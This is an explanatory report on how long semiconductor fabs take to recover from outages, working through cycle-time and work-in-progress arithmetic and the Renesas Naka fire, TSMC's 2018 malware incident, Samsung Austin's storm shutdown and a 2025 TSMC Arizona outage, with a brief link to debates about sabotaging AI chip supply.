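# What chip factory outages show about the fragility of chip production

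## How a chip is made and why a stopped production line is slow to refill

Computer chips are electronic circuits that manufacturers build layer by layer on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The factories, called fabs, are among the most expensive buildings in the world and normally run day and night. Fires, malware, bad chemicals, power cuts and earthquakes have all halted fabs. Their owners have often published how long recovery took, which ranged from days to months.

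A long interruption in chip production could now also hold back AI developers. They train their models in data centers full of specialised processors, and a developer that wants a much larger model usually needs more processors than it already has. Some writers on security policy expect governments to exploit this sort of dependence. Their thesis, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), is that states will sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. Whether the fab or the data center is the more fragile part of such a project depends largely on how long each takes to recover. For a fab, that depends largely on the wafers that were partway through production when it stopped.

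### One wafer's route

One machine coats a blank wafer with a light-sensitive film, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the film through a mask, and other machines etch that pattern into the layer underneath and add conducting or insulating material. Infineon, a German chipmaker, describes a polishing step that then removes the excess with micrometre accuracy. The wafer returns to the same groups of machines for each new layer, so wafers on their first and last layers may wait in the same queue.

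How often it goes round depends on the chip. Bosch's plant in Dresden, which Semiconductor Digest described as it started up in 2021, puts power chips for cars through some 250 steps and more complex integrated circuits through some 700. STMicroelectronics' *The semiconductor value chain* gives more than 300 steps for a chip. At the advanced end the numbers are larger: the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* (2021), a post by the American trade body, counts up to 1,400, and AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* expected well over 1,000 for the 3nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors. (Labels such as "3nm" name a generation of manufacturing technology; the smaller the number, the newer the generation.)

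All of this takes place in filtered air, because one speck of dust can ruin a circuit. Bosch says its wafer production tolerates only one particle per cubic foot of air, while ordinary air contains 100,000. The wafers travel between machines in closed carriers. The machines need steady electricity and a constant supply of very pure gases and chemicals, and a fab that loses any of these has to stop even if nothing has broken.

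A wafer's cycle time is the time it takes to go from entering the production line to leaving it finished. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026), a paper on running fabs with machine learning, divides cycle time into processing, waiting and transport, and waiting makes up most of it. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis that analysed a wafer fab's production records, found that half of the products spent more than 70% of their time in the fab waiting for a machine. This is mostly because owners want expensive machines kept busy, and queues form at machines that are rarely idle. The Semiconductor Industry Association reports that fabs typically run above 80% of capacity when demand is high, with some between 90% and 100%.

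Published cycle times run from weeks to several months:

- Bosch's power chips in Dresden took six weeks and its integrated circuits more than ten. For its wafer production in general the company gives up to 14 weeks.
- The Semiconductor Industry Association put the industry average in 2021 at about 12 weeks, with 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes.
- For 2nm, the newest generation, van Gerven (2025), in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*, gives a typical 120 days, or about 17 weeks.

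The article that gives the last figure also gives a much lower one from Rapidus, a Japanese newcomer, which says it will finish 2nm wafers in 50 days and urgent lots in 15. Rapidus does not plan mass production before 2027, so those are targets not yet met at volume. AI processors belong at the slow end of the list. Lapedus, citing the research firm TrendForce, reports in *Foundryecosystem Report* that they moved from 4nm to 3nm between late 2025 and 2026.

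### Yield and qualification

Some of the chips on a finished wafer don't work. Yield is the share that do, and with a new process it can be low for a long time. The Semiconductor Industry Association allows around 24 weeks for perfecting a process and ramping up its yield and volume. Clarke's *TSMC opens up 2nm wafer fab, races to mass production* cites reported yields of 60 to 70% for TSMC's 2nm process in the spring before volume production. A mature fab that restarts should not have to relearn its process from the beginning, but machines that technicians have cleaned, repaired or replaced may not behave exactly as they did before, which could lower yield. If yield falls from 70% to 60%, the plant ships a seventh fewer working chips from the same number of wafers, so an owner who reports only that wafer output is back to normal may be overstating the recovery.

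Qualification is the set of tests that a machine, material or plant must pass before its output may be sold. After an outage, engineers have to requalify whatever they repaired or replaced before they use it on saleable wafers. Customers who consider moving their orders elsewhere face the bigger task of qualifying a new plant, because a chip design fits the process of the fab that makes it. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* estimates that products of the same technology share about 90% of their sequence of steps, and products of different technologies only about half. According to the World Economic Forum's *When the chips are down* (2022), switching manufacturers typically adds a year or more, since engineers must alter the design to suit the new process and some chips contain the first manufacturer's intellectual property. Waiting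 for the first plant to recover is therefore nearly always quicker, unless the customer has already qualified a second one.

### What is on the line when it stops

Work in progress is the number of unfinished wafers on the line at a given moment. A short formula gives its size:

work in progress = output rate × cycle time

This is a case of Little's Law, a result about queues that John Little published in 1961. If every wafer stays 90 days and 1,000 finish each day, the line must hold the next 90 days' output, or 90,000 wafers. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, use the law to calculate a chip factory's cycle time from the number of wafers on the line. A plant that starts 1,000 wafers a day and has on average 45,000 on the line must have a cycle time of 45 days. They stress that the law is a mathematical theorem, so there is no need to test it on the factory floor. It does require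 a steady state, with wafers entering and leaving at stable average rates.

For a plant that finishes 1,000 wafers a day with a 90-day cycle, the formula gives 1,000 × 90 = 90,000 unfinished wafers, all of them at risk when the plant stops. A plant this size is not unusual. Clarke reports that a single module of TSMC's 2nm fab in Kaohsiung aimed for 30,000 wafer starts a month, or about 1,000 a day. With van Gerven's 120-day cycle, that module would hold about 120,000 unfinished wafers.

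Multiplying the rate at which wafers start by the cycle time overstates the number on the line, because some wafers are scrapped partway. INFICON's guide to applying the law in fabs describes a plant that starts 5,000 wafers a week with a four-week cycle, which suggests 20,000 on the line. Including the scrapped wafers, the average stay is 3.5 weeks, so the line actually holds 17,500. The 90,000 in the example above avoids this overstatement because it is based on the rate at which wafers finish, and therefore counts only the wafers that would have come out.

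Suppose this plant stops for ten days. We can picture the line as 90 batches of 1,000 wafers, each started one day after the last.

If all 90 batches survive, the oldest is one day from completion when the machines restart, so the plant ships it the next day and another batch each day after that. Customers lose ten days of output. If the plant has to scrap all 90 batches, the repair may take the same ten days, but the plant then has to start again with blank wafers, and the first of these take about 90 days to finish. The loss comes to 100 days of output, or 100,000 wafers, which is ten times as much.

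Most real cases fall between the two, and a rule of thumb follows from the same picture:

output lost, in days ≈ length of the stoppage + share of work in progress lost × cycle time

With a third of the wafers gone, the ten-day stoppage results in 10 + 30 = 40 lost production days, meaning days of normal full output. When the loss reaches customers depends on which wafers were lost. If the losses are spread evenly over the line, the plant ships again at once, but at two-thirds of its usual rate for the next 90 days. If the losses all fall on wafers between 30 and 60 days old, shipments are normal for a month after the restart and then stop for a month, so most of the loss reaches customers well after the plant is running again.

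This arithmetic is idealised. An emptied line has no queues, so the first wafers could in principle come out much sooner than day 90. If 70% of a 90-day cycle is waiting, as it was for half of the products in the thesis, only 27 days of processing and transport remain. Rapidus's figure of 15 days for urgent lots, against 50 for the rest, also depends on cutting the waiting time, though the company has yet to achieve it at volume. However, the machines have to pass their tests before any wafers move, and queues build up again once the plant starts its usual 1,000 wafers a day. One cycle is probably a fair estimate of the time until normal output returns, but too long for the first good wafer.

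TSMC's launch of its 3nm process shows an empty line filling up without an accident. The company said that mass production would begin in the second half of 2022 but that revenue would arrive only in the first quarter of 2023. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, explained in remarks reported by AnandTech that "it takes cycle time to have all those wafer out." SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, defended TSMC against talk of a delay by arguing that shipments start later than production. The case shows that even a healthy fab with willing customers can go a quarter or so between its first wafers and its first sales. It doesn't establish how long a refill takes after an outage, because a new process ramps up more slowly than a repaired one should.

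### From the fab to the data center

An AI processor needs several more stages after its wafer is finished, and only a handful of firms can carry out each one. One of these stages, advanced packaging, joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data quickly enough to keep it busy. SemiAnalysis describes a design in which the processor and memory sit together on a thin slab of silicon, which in turn sits on a package substrate. TSMC's version of this packaging, called CoWoS, is used in virtually all high-end AI chips.

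Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the hardware behind AI, estimates that a finished processor wafer spends one to four weeks in testing and dicing (cutting into separate chips), then about eight weeks in packaging, final assembly and further tests. Ordinary chips take less time, six weeks according to the Semiconductor Industry Association and four to eight according to ECIA, a trade association for electronic components.

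The memory is made in separate fabs, with a cycle time that is presumably also measured in months. It is made at the same time as the processor, and packaging cannot begin until both are ready, so the slower one determines when packaging starts. A shortage of memory would leave good processors unused. Some units also fail during packaging, which is expensive because a bad joint can scrap the processor and the memory together.

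| Stage | Approximate time | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafer through the fab, advanced process | 14–20 weeks | Semiconductor Industry Association |
| High-bandwidth memory | parallel to the processor; ready before packaging starts | Epoch AI |
| Testing and dicing of the finished wafer | 1–4 weeks | Epoch AI |
| Advanced packaging, final assembly and test | about 8 weeks | Epoch AI |
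| Server assembly, racks, networking, installation | outside Epoch AI's estimates | – |

The sequential stages add up to 23 to 32 weeks from blank wafer to finished AI chip module, or roughly five to seven months. The later stages are less certain than they look in the table. For the lag between making the processor and selling the module, Epoch AI assumes ten weeks from the finished wafer in one method, 12 weeks on another page and about 16 on a third. None of these estimates includes the time needed to build the module into a server with ordinary processors and networking, ship the server to a building with enough power and cooling, install it and test it. The time these steps add depends as much on the state of the building as on the hardware.

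The stages after the fab also work as a buffer. Suppose the example plant loses all its wafers and ships nothing for 100 days. Everything that left it before the stoppage is still going through testing and packaging, which takes ten weeks by Epoch AI's figure, so finished modules would keep arriving for about 70 days, stop for 100, and resume around day 170. The gap comes later but lasts just as long, unless somebody holds stock to fill it. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, held $8.8 billion of finished goods at the end of January 2026, valued at production cost and covering all of its products, and another $8.8 billion of work in progress. Epoch AI guesses that about 70% of those half-made units had already reached packaging, where a stoppage at the processor fab could no longer affect them.

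## The Renesas fire of 2021 and the three dates of a recovery

The imaginary plant in the previous section stopped and returned to its full rate ten days later. Real fabs recover gradually, so there are at least three ways to measure how long one was down. One can count the days to the restart, when wafers begin to move again; to full capacity, when the line can process as many wafers as before; or to recovered shipments, when customers receive as many chips as before. The dates normally fall in that order. A fab can restart while some machines are still missing, but it needs them all working to reach full capacity. Shipments then recover only after a normal flow of wafers has gone through the whole line.

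Renesas, a Japanese company whose chips go into cars and industrial equipment, had a fire at its Naka factory northeast of Tokyo on 19 March 2021. It published numbered updates on the repair until late June and took questions about it on its quarterly calls with analysts. Outsiders can therefore date each stage of the recovery, at least roughly, and compare the company's forecasts with what happened.

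### A fire in a twentieth of the clean room

An electrical fault set a copper-plating machine alight at 2:47 in the morning, and the fire was out by 8:12. According to Renesas' *Notice Regarding the Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory (Naka Factory) Fire (Summary of Updates)* (2021), the fire burned about 600 of the 12,000 square metres of clean room on its floor and 11 machines, about 2% of those in the building. No employees were hurt and the building was sound. But the fire damaged the air conditioning and the pure water supply, and it left soot in a room that has to be almost free of dust.

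Production stopped throughout N3, the building that holds Naka's 300mm wafer line, while the site's 200mm line in another building kept running. The fire did not touch N3's upper floor, but the two floors work as a single line, and according to Renesas' *UPDATE 3* (2021), the company could not have made or shipped anything by running the upper floor alone. Because wafers return repeatedly to the same machines, losing one group of machines eventually holds up nearly every wafer.

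Renesas' *UPDATE 4* (2021) reported that by 30 March inspection had found 12 more machines affected by the fire, bringing the total to 23. Some press accounts, including Verdict's, counted all 23 as destroyed, although the company described only the first 11 as burned. The update also reported that about three-quarters of the unfinished wafers in N3 were undamaged and could still be made into products.

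Before any of those wafers could move, workers had to clean the clean room's floor and the space under it, the walls, and the area above the ceiling, and replace the ceiling's air filters. According to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021), partner companies, equipment makers, materials suppliers and construction firms sent as many as 1,600 people a day. The clean room was operating again on the evening of 9 April, three weeks after the fire.

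### Restart, full capacity, recovered shipments

Renesas restarted production at 9 am on 17 April, 29 days after the fire, keeping the promise it had made in the first days to resume within a month. That date is a poor measure of the recovery, because capacity at the restart was just under 10% of its level before the fire, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021). The company's targets were 30% by the end of that week, 50% by the end of April and 100% by the end of May.

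The recovery soon fell behind schedule. On 28 April, in Renesas' *First Quarter of the Year Ended December 31, 2021 Conference Call* (2021), the chief executive, Hidetoshi Shibata, said the plant was at a little less than 40% of capacity. He said he would like to catch up as soon as May began, but admitted that this was "including my wishful thinking". Renesas' *UPDATE 9* (2021) reported capacity of 88% at the end of May. Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) announced on 25 June that N3 had returned to 100% the previous evening, on day 97, more than three weeks later than the target.

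Most of this delay seems to come down to deliveries. At the end of March Renesas expected to obtain 11 of the 23 machines within April, and it warned that some might not come until after June. By 19 April the picture was much better:

- 17 machines were due within April and one in May.
- One still had no agreed delivery date.
- Renesas could do without the other four for a while, because the new machines had more capacity than the old ones and because other plants could take over some of the work.

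The last machine Renesas needed, a polisher, arrived on 27 May, ten weeks after the fire. The company then took about four more weeks to reach full capacity, instead of the two or three it had planned. So the plant had most of its capacity back within about ten weeks, and the rest depended on very few machines.

Shipments took even longer to recover. On 30 March Renesas expected to start shipping the surviving first-floor wafers about 60 days after the fire and the second-floor wafers after about 90, and to return to normal shipments after about 100. Renesas didn't explain the order in its update, but the first-floor wafers were presumably nearer to completion, because copper plating makes the wiring, which comes late in a wafer's route. The forecast depended on Renesas obtaining all the necessary machines by the end of April, and the polisher came nearly four weeks late. The table shows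 how the forecasts changed.

| Date | Renesas's forecasts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | within a month (21 March) | 17 April, day 29 |
| Full capacity | end of May (19 April), then mid-June (1 June) | 24 June, day 97 |
| Recovered shipments | about day 100, or 27 June (30 March); 7 to 10 days later (19 April); around the third week of July (25 June) | roughly 90% on 29 July, day 132; Renesas then expected to pass 100% in mid-August, about day 150 |

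The last of the three dates, mid-August, is the least certain because it was itself a forecast. The company was almost exactly right about the restart, off by more than three weeks on full capacity, and probably off by about seven weeks on shipments. This pattern is roughly what one would expect, because a restart depends mostly on cleaning and repair, which an owner can speed up by sending more people. Full capacity depends on other companies' delivery dates, and shipments depend on all of this plus any breakdowns along the way.

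The dates are also easy to mix up. Renesas forecast that shipments would take about 100 days to recover, as The Japan Times correctly reported, but AutoTechInsight's *Renesas could take about 100 days to reach normal production* applied the forecast to production. Full capacity returned on day 97, so anyone relying on the AutoTechInsight article would later have concluded that the forecast was excellent, when for shipments it was too short by about half.

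By July the plant had all the machines it needed, but it still had problems. In Renesas' *Second Quarter of the Year Ended December 31, 2021 Conference Call* (2021), held on 29 July, Shibata blamed a series of equipment faults. Some came from the large new parts that technicians had fitted after the fire, which needed adjustment. A lithography machine also stood idle until a failed part could be replaced, which he thought was unrelated to the fire. He said small faults like these happen all the time, and a fab normally absorbs them with its stocks and a little extra capacity. Naka had neither to spare, so "even a single minor problem can suddenly affect production and shipments".

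On the same call he said that the number of wafers coming off the line that week was about 30% above normal capacity. Later in the call he said 70% above the level before the fire, so the exact figure is doubtful. Naka was therefore producing more wafers than before the fire while shipping fewer chips. The difference arose in the stages after the fab, where Renesas reported that shortages of packaging capacity and materials were holding up unfinished products across the company.

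### Counting lost production days

Neither 29 days nor 97 is a good measure of how much production Naka lost. The first ignores the slow climb after the restart, and the second treats a day at 88% of capacity as if it were a day at zero. A better measure adds up the missing share of capacity over time:

lost production days = sum, over every day of the outage, of (1 − that day's capacity ÷ normal capacity)

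A day with the plant shut counts as 1 lost day, a day at 50% capacity as 0.5 and a day at 88% as 0.12. Renesas published capacity for only a few dates, so the days in between have to be estimated, most simply by drawing a straight line from one date to the next. The average share of capacity missing in each period is then halfway between the shares missing at its start and end.

| Period | Days | Capacity, start to end | Average share missing | Lost production days |
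|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March – 17 April | 29 | 0% | 100% | 29.0 |
| 17 – 24 April | 7 | 10% to 30% (target) | 80% | 5.6 |
| 24 – 30 April | 6 | 30% (target) to 50% (target) | 60% | 3.6 |
| 30 April – 31 May | 31 | 50% (target) to 88% | 31% | 9.6 |
| 31 May – 24 June | 24 | 88% to 100% | 6% | 1.4 |
| Total | 97 | | | about 49 |

The plant was below full capacity for 97 days and lost about 50 days of production. Well over half of the loss came before the restart. The last 24 days, which Renesas spent getting from 88% to 100%, accounted for less than a day and a half of it. The long wait for the polisher made headlines but added little to the total loss.

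The 30% and 50% in the table were targets, and Renesas missed the second. Replacing both with the figure of just under 40% that Shibata gave for 28 April raises the total only slightly, to about 51 days. The assumption that capacity rose in straight lines matters more, since it probably rose in jumps as machines came on. If capacity never fell between the reported dates, the loss must be between about 40 days, if every jump came at the start of its period, and about 62, if every jump came at the end. The one known interruption, when smoke came from a power panel on 21 April, was over the same evening, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 7* (2021).

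The fire also ruined about a quarter of the work in progress. Those wafers had already used machine time, so their loss adds to the missing capacity. By the previous section's rule of thumb, it equals the output of a quarter of the cycle time. Renesas expected about 70 days between the restart and normal shipments, which suggests a cycle of about ten weeks, and the industry average was about 12 weeks. A quarter of ten to 12 weeks is 17 to 21 days. In all, customers therefore lost perhaps 70 days of N3's normal output, before subtracting anything that Renesas made elsewhere or made up later by running the line above its old rate.

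The company's accounts allow a rough check of the estimate from capacity. Renesas valued N3's output at about 13 billion yen a month. In April it expected the fire to cost 23 billion yen of sales in the second quarter, or about 1.8 months of production. The actual loss was 18.7 billion yen, or a little over 1.4 months (about 44 days), which is similar to the estimate from capacity. But this figure covers only April to June, and shipments were still below normal in July, so it is better evidence of a minimum loss of six weeks than of a maximum.

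### What it meant for carmakers

About two-thirds of the 300mm line was for cars, according to Argus Media's *Chip plant closure pressures Japanese car output* (2021), and the fire came during a worldwide chip shortage. Renesas held only about 2 billion yen of finished products from N3, less than five days of output. In April Shibata said that stocks at Renesas and its distributors had hit bottom and that products were being used as soon as they were made. An earthquake in February had already ruined some of the company's unfinished wafers.

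It is much harder to say how many cars went unbuilt because of the fire. Carmakers had idle production lines before it happened. *July 2021 Industrial Production* (Kishikawa, 2021) attributes that month's cuts in Japanese vehicle output to the chip shortage and to lockdowns in Southeast Asia, which disrupted the supply chain directly. In its *Third Quarter of the Year Ended December 31, 2021 Conference Call* (2021), Renesas linked carmakers' cuts between July and September to the situation in Malaysia. The fire probably made the shortage deeper and longer, since N3 was shipping less than normal into August, but these causes overlapped, and the fire's share of the lost output can't be determined from the production figures.

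Renesas's accounts are a poor guide to the harm the fire caused. Its sales rose 7% in the quarter after the fire, even though the fire reduced them by a net 12.6 billion yen, less than 6% of the total. A carmaker could lose far more than the value of the missing chips, because a car that lacks one part can't leave the factory.

### Why it did not take longer

Renesas returned to full capacity in 97 days, which was quick for a plant that had lost 23 machines and its clean room, but much of that speed was due to circumstances that another fab might not have. The fire damaged only one place, whereas the 2011 earthquake had damaged far more of the same site at once. The structure was sound, 95% of the floor where the fire occurred had not burned, and most of the wafers survived.

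Other companies also contributed heavily to the recovery. The work of 1,600 people a day made it possible to get a contaminated clean room running again in three weeks. The equipment makers mattered at least as much, because the number of machines due within April rose from 11 to 17 in under three weeks of talks. Chipmakers everywhere were trying to expand that year, so the equipment makers presumably served Renesas ahead of other customers. The speed of the recovery therefore depended on Renesas being the only one in urgent need. If several fabs had burned in the same month, suppliers could not have put all of them first, and the last machine might well have taken much longer than ten weeks.

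The fast recovery was also expensive. In July Renesas expected to invest about 28 billion yen to replace burned equipment and stabilise production, more than the value of two months of N3's output. Renesas' *UPDATE 8* (2021) put the expected loss of operating profit in the first half of the year at 23.9 billion yen.

Alternative production reduced customers' losses while Naka was being repaired. About two-thirds of N3's products could technically be made elsewhere, either in Renesas's other plants or by outside manufacturers. Renesas estimated in March that if it had to replace two months of N3's output, outside manufacturers could cover over 90% of the products suited to them, and in April it raised the estimate to 98%. Its own plants took on older products, TSMC made 300mm wafers, and an overseas company handled a special process that Renesas had previously done only in-house. Together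 with sales from stock and faster purchases of scarce materials, this recovered about 6 billion yen of second-quarter sales, equivalent to two weeks of N3's production.

Renesas gained only two weeks by moving production, although it could move two-thirds of its products. Demand had filled the other plants too, and Renesas had warned from the start that it could not move everything at once. No other plant could make the remaining third, so customers had to wait for Naka to recover. An outage at a fab that makes AI processors would be harder to work around. Renesas was expanding Naka for 40nm chips, which TSMC had been making for years, while very few plants could take over a 3nm design.

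## Stoppages that leave the machines intact: TSMC's 2018 malware and losses of power or gas

After the Naka fire, Renesas had to clean a contaminated clean room and wait ten weeks for its last new machine. A fab can also stop without losing any equipment, because its computers fail or because it loses power, water or gas. In 2018 malware stopped some of TSMC's machines for three days at most, and the company was back at full output soon after engineers fixed the fault. But Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, took about six weeks to get back to 90% of normal production after a winter storm in 2021.

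### TSMC's three days in August 2018

On the evening of 3 August 2018, a virus began disabling computers and production machines in TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. It came in with a new machine that staff had connected without checking it for malware. Chen, who covered the company's news conference for the Taipei Times, identifies it as a variant of WannaCry, a worm that had spread around the world the year before. Wei, the chief executive, denied that anyone had targeted the company. According to Fortune's *iPhone Chipmaker Works to Recover After Getting Hit by Computer Virus* (2018), the chief financial officer, Lora Ho, said that viruses had attacked TSMC before but had never affected its production lines.

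TSMC (2018) announced on Sunday 5 August that it had restored about 80% of the affected machines by 14:00 and expected to finish the next day. On Monday it told reporters that it had fully recovered, and it gave the same date in its annual report. The 7nm fabs, then the company's most advanced, took the longest to recover.

Press accounts differ on how long the halt lasted. SecurityWeek's *Chip Giant TSMC Says WannaCry Behind Production Halt* gives two days, while other reports had some machines offline for four to five. By TSMC's own dates, the halt began on Friday evening, and four in five of the affected machines were working by 14:00 on Sunday, a little under two days later. The rest were back by Monday, so no machine was down for more than about three days. The longer figure seems to come from dating both milestones a day late, to Monday and Tuesday, and then counting the first and last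 days as whole ones.

### What the virus cost, and whether TSMC made it up

On the Sunday, TSMC expected the virus to reduce third-quarter revenue by about 3% and gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips) by about one percentage point. On the Monday, it lowered its estimate of the lost revenue to 2%, or roughly $170 million.

The quarter had 92 days, so 3% of its sales is about 2.8 days of sales for the whole company, and 2% is about 1.8 days. That is a lot for a virus that reached only some of the machines and was mostly gone within two days. It may have hit the fabs that earned most of the money, or the stopped machines may have held up working ones, as happened at Naka. TSMC didn't publish the share of its machines that the virus reached, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

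TSMC booked a cost of NT$2,596 million in the third quarter, which it converts to $85 million in its discussion of business risks. This is almost exactly 1% of that quarter's revenue of NT$260 billion, so the estimate for gross margin was about right. The $85 million is money that TSMC lost, while the $170 million is the value of chips that would ship late, so the two can't be added. The charge may include some scrapped wafers, but the accounts give only the total. Ho said that TSMC would owe customers no penalties for late delivery and that insurers offered no cover for this kind of loss.

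TSMC also said on the Sunday that it was confident of recovering the delayed shipments in the fourth quarter. In October, TSMC (2018) reported that it had already recovered about 75% of them before the end of September. Third-quarter revenue was $8.49 billion, in the middle of the $8.45 to $8.55 billion range the company had forecast before the virus struck. Even in August, the month of the stoppage, revenue was 22.4% higher than in July (TSMC, 2018).

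The remaining quarter of the shipments, worth about $42 million, probably went out in the fourth quarter, because TSMC was selling more then than in the third. TSMC (2019) reported fourth-quarter revenue of $9.40 billion, at the midpoint of its forecast, and on TSMC's *TSM Q4 2018 Earnings Call* Ho attributed a small rise in gross margin partly to the absence of the virus. Neither fact proves that the last shipments went out, since $42 million is less than half the width of the forecast range and too small to notice in the total.

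In August TSMC kept its forecast that 2018 revenue would grow by a high single-digit percentage, but in October it cut the figure to about 6.5%. In TSMC's *Q3 FY2018 Earnings Call Transcript* (2018), Wei attributed the cut to weak demand from cryptocurrency miners. The malware explains little of the cut, because even if TSMC had never delivered the missing $42 million, which is half a percent of one quarter's sales, annual growth would have fallen by little more than a tenth of a percentage point.

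Analysts had expected this. Reuters' *TSMC computer virus hit may delay Apple shipments, but impact limited* (2018) reported their view that TSMC had prepared for such disruptions. In terms of the 90 batches in the first section, the virus held up the line for two or three days and most batches seem to have survived, so output arrived late and then caught up.

### Austin, February 2021

In mid-February 2021 a severe winter storm cut power and water in much of Texas. According to The Korea Times (2021), the state government ordered chipmakers to halt their plants, including the one where Samsung makes chips for other companies. Data Center Dynamics reported that the storm also hit NXP's and Infineon's fabs, while data centers in the state kept running.

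On a call with investors on 29 April, Han Seung-hoon, an executive in Samsung's contract chipmaking business, said that the stoppage had affected about 71,000 wafers and cost 300 to 400 billion won, or about $270 to $360 million. The loss came from a single site and was three to four times what the virus cost TSMC.

Accounts of the call differ slightly on when the plant recovered. The Korea Times dates full recovery to 31 March, when production reached 90%. According to Kim's *Austin Plant Shutdown Damage Estimated at 300 to 400 Billion KRW*, Samsung passed 90% of capacity on 31 March and was back to normal by the day of the call. The second version is more likely, since a plant at 90% has not fully recovered. It puts the return to full capacity six to ten weeks after the storm. ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million* describes a four-week shutdown, which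 is consistent with this if the four weeks ended at the restart.

It is unclear how many of the 71,000 wafers were damaged and how many were never made. Kim describes them as damaged, but Han's explanation, as quoted by ChannelNews, was a disruption "due to the stopping and recovering of the fab", which could cover both. Spread over 28 days, 71,000 wafers comes to about 2,500 a day, which a large fab could process, so a four-week gap in production might account for all of them. They might equally be mostly wafers spoiled partway through production. Samsung did not say that 71,000 wafers were scrapped.

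Recovery took much longer than the storm. A fab without power loses its air filtration and its control over temperature and humidity, and its machines cool down and drift from their settings. Restoring and requalifying everything may take weeks, even though every machine is still there. TSMC's statements about its 2018 outage mentioned only computers and machines, so the clean rooms presumably kept their air filtration and power throughout.

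Han said that the authorities had announced the Austin outage beforehand, which gave Samsung time to prepare, and that he thought the plant had returned to normal earlier than expected. Without that warning, which other plants may not get, the plant would probably have lost more wafers and taken longer to recover.

### Arizona, September 2025

A much shorter interruption at TSMC's first plant in Arizona shows more directly how a fab can lose days of output by stopping for a few hours, although the evidence for it is weaker. According to Culpium's *TSMC Arizona Outage Saw Fab Halt, Apple Wafers Scrapped*, a power fault at a supplier, Linde, interrupted the flow of industrial gases in mid-September 2025. The fab shut for at least a few hours, and TSMC scrapped thousands of wafers it was making for clients including Apple, Nvidia and AMD.

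Culpium attributes all of this to people it does not name, and TSMC declined to address the disruption in its reply to Culpium. *TSMC confirms September power outage at Fab 21 in Arizona*, in Tom's Hardware, dates the event to late September and reports that a TSMC representative acknowledged a power outage at a supplier but did not confirm any lost wafers. The outage is therefore well established, but the number of wafers lost remains unconfirmed.

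Profits don't show clearly how much the outage cost, either. Net income at the Arizona unit fell 99% in the third quarter, to $1.4 million, which implies a drop of very roughly $140 million. Digitimes attributes the fall to the outage, while TSMC's spokesperson attributed it to the cost of starting construction on the plant's third phase. If TSMC had scrapped 5,000 wafers, it would have had to lose about $28,000 on each for the outage to explain the whole drop, compared with $4,000 to $5,000 per affected wafer at Austin. Arizona makes far more advanced chips, so its wafers are worth more, but the gap is wide enough to make it doubtful that the outage caused the whole drop. It could still have caused a good part of it.

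A stoppage of a few hours can ruin thousands of wafers because some steps have to follow each other closely, or the exposed surface of the wafer changes before the next layer goes on. According to Wccftech's *TSMC's Leading-Edge Chip Plant Suffers 90% Voltage Drop*, a chipmaker has to scrap the wafers in process when the power fails because the stages cannot tolerate an interruption. Wafers waiting in sealed carriers between less sensitive steps are more likely to survive, which would explain why TSMC reportedly lost thousands in Arizona and not everything on the line.

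TSMC said that backup power kept one of its most advanced fabs in Taiwan running through the large voltage drop in Wccftech's headline. Tom's Hardware notes that the Arizona fab has generators too, but it still lost wafers because the electricity failed at its gas supplier, not at the fab. Culpium adds that TSMC handles much of its own gas supply in Taiwan but contracted it out in Arizona.

The harm to customers was probably small. Culpium's sources called it negligible because the plant's capacity was still quite small and TSMC had already made many of the same products in Taiwan. Those reasons will apply less as TSMC moves more advanced production to Arizona.

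### Hours of downtime and wafers lost

| Stoppage | Time stopped | Wafers | Time to normal output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan, August 2018 | about 2 days for most affected machines, 3 at most | no figure published | machines restored in 3 days; 75% of delayed shipments made up within 8 weeks | $85 million |
| Samsung, Austin, February 2021 | about 4 weeks (ChannelNews) | 71,000 affected | 90% after about 6 weeks; full after 6 to 10 | $270–360 million |
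| TSMC, Arizona, September 2025 | at least a few hours (Culpium) | thousands scrapped (Culpium) | no figure published | no figure published |

In the table, the length of a stoppage is a poor guide to the loss. By the rule of thumb from the first section, the example plant, which finishes 1,000 wafers a day, loses two days of output in a two-day stoppage that spares every wafer. It loses about two and a half times as much in a six-hour stoppage that ruins 5,000 unfinished wafers, because the ruined wafers add five days of lost output to the quarter of a day lost while the plant is stopped.

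The real cases don't separate the two effects this cleanly. Austin had both a long stoppage and many affected wafers. The contrast between Taiwan and Arizona is sharper, but it depends on Culpium's sources and on the assumption that the virus ruined few wafers. If much of TSMC's $85 million was for scrapped wafers, the difference between the cases would shrink. The best evidence may be a case in which no machines stopped suddenly. In January 2019, TSMC found that a batch of bad chemicals had contaminated wafers in one of its fabs, and it recorded a loss of NT$3.4 billion in its accounts, almost a third more than its loss from the virus.

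A failure of the controlled environment also makes the repair longer. TSMC could restore its machines one by one as engineers cleaned each computer, but at Austin, as at Naka, the owner first had to bring a shared space back to its normal condition.

### After 2018

After the virus of August 2018, TSMC introduced an automated system that prevents staff from repeating the mistake of installing an unprotected machine. It also strengthened its firewalls and network controls to keep a virus from spreading between machines and between fabs, which would limit the damage from unforeseen mistakes. Wei pointed out that updating the software on existing machines is still difficult because it requires the cooperation of their makers and has to wait for downtime, which a busy fab tries to avoid. TSMC warns investors in its annual report that it cannot rule out another attack.

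Later incidents suggest that chipmakers are also exposed through their suppliers. In February 2023 ransomware disrupted MKS Instruments, an American firm whose components go into chipmaking machines. MKS expected to lose about $200 million of revenue that quarter, and Applied Materials, one of the largest makers of those machines, told investors it expected the attack to reduce its own sales by about $250 million. No fab had stopped, but some would have received new equipment late. In August 2024 an attack hit an American chipmaker, Microchip Technology, which said that some of its factories were running below normal levels. About three weeks later it reported that it had largely restored its operations. That was several times as long as TSMC needed in 2018 but shorter than the recoveries at Austin and Naka.

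## Contamination: when the damage is found weeks after it is done

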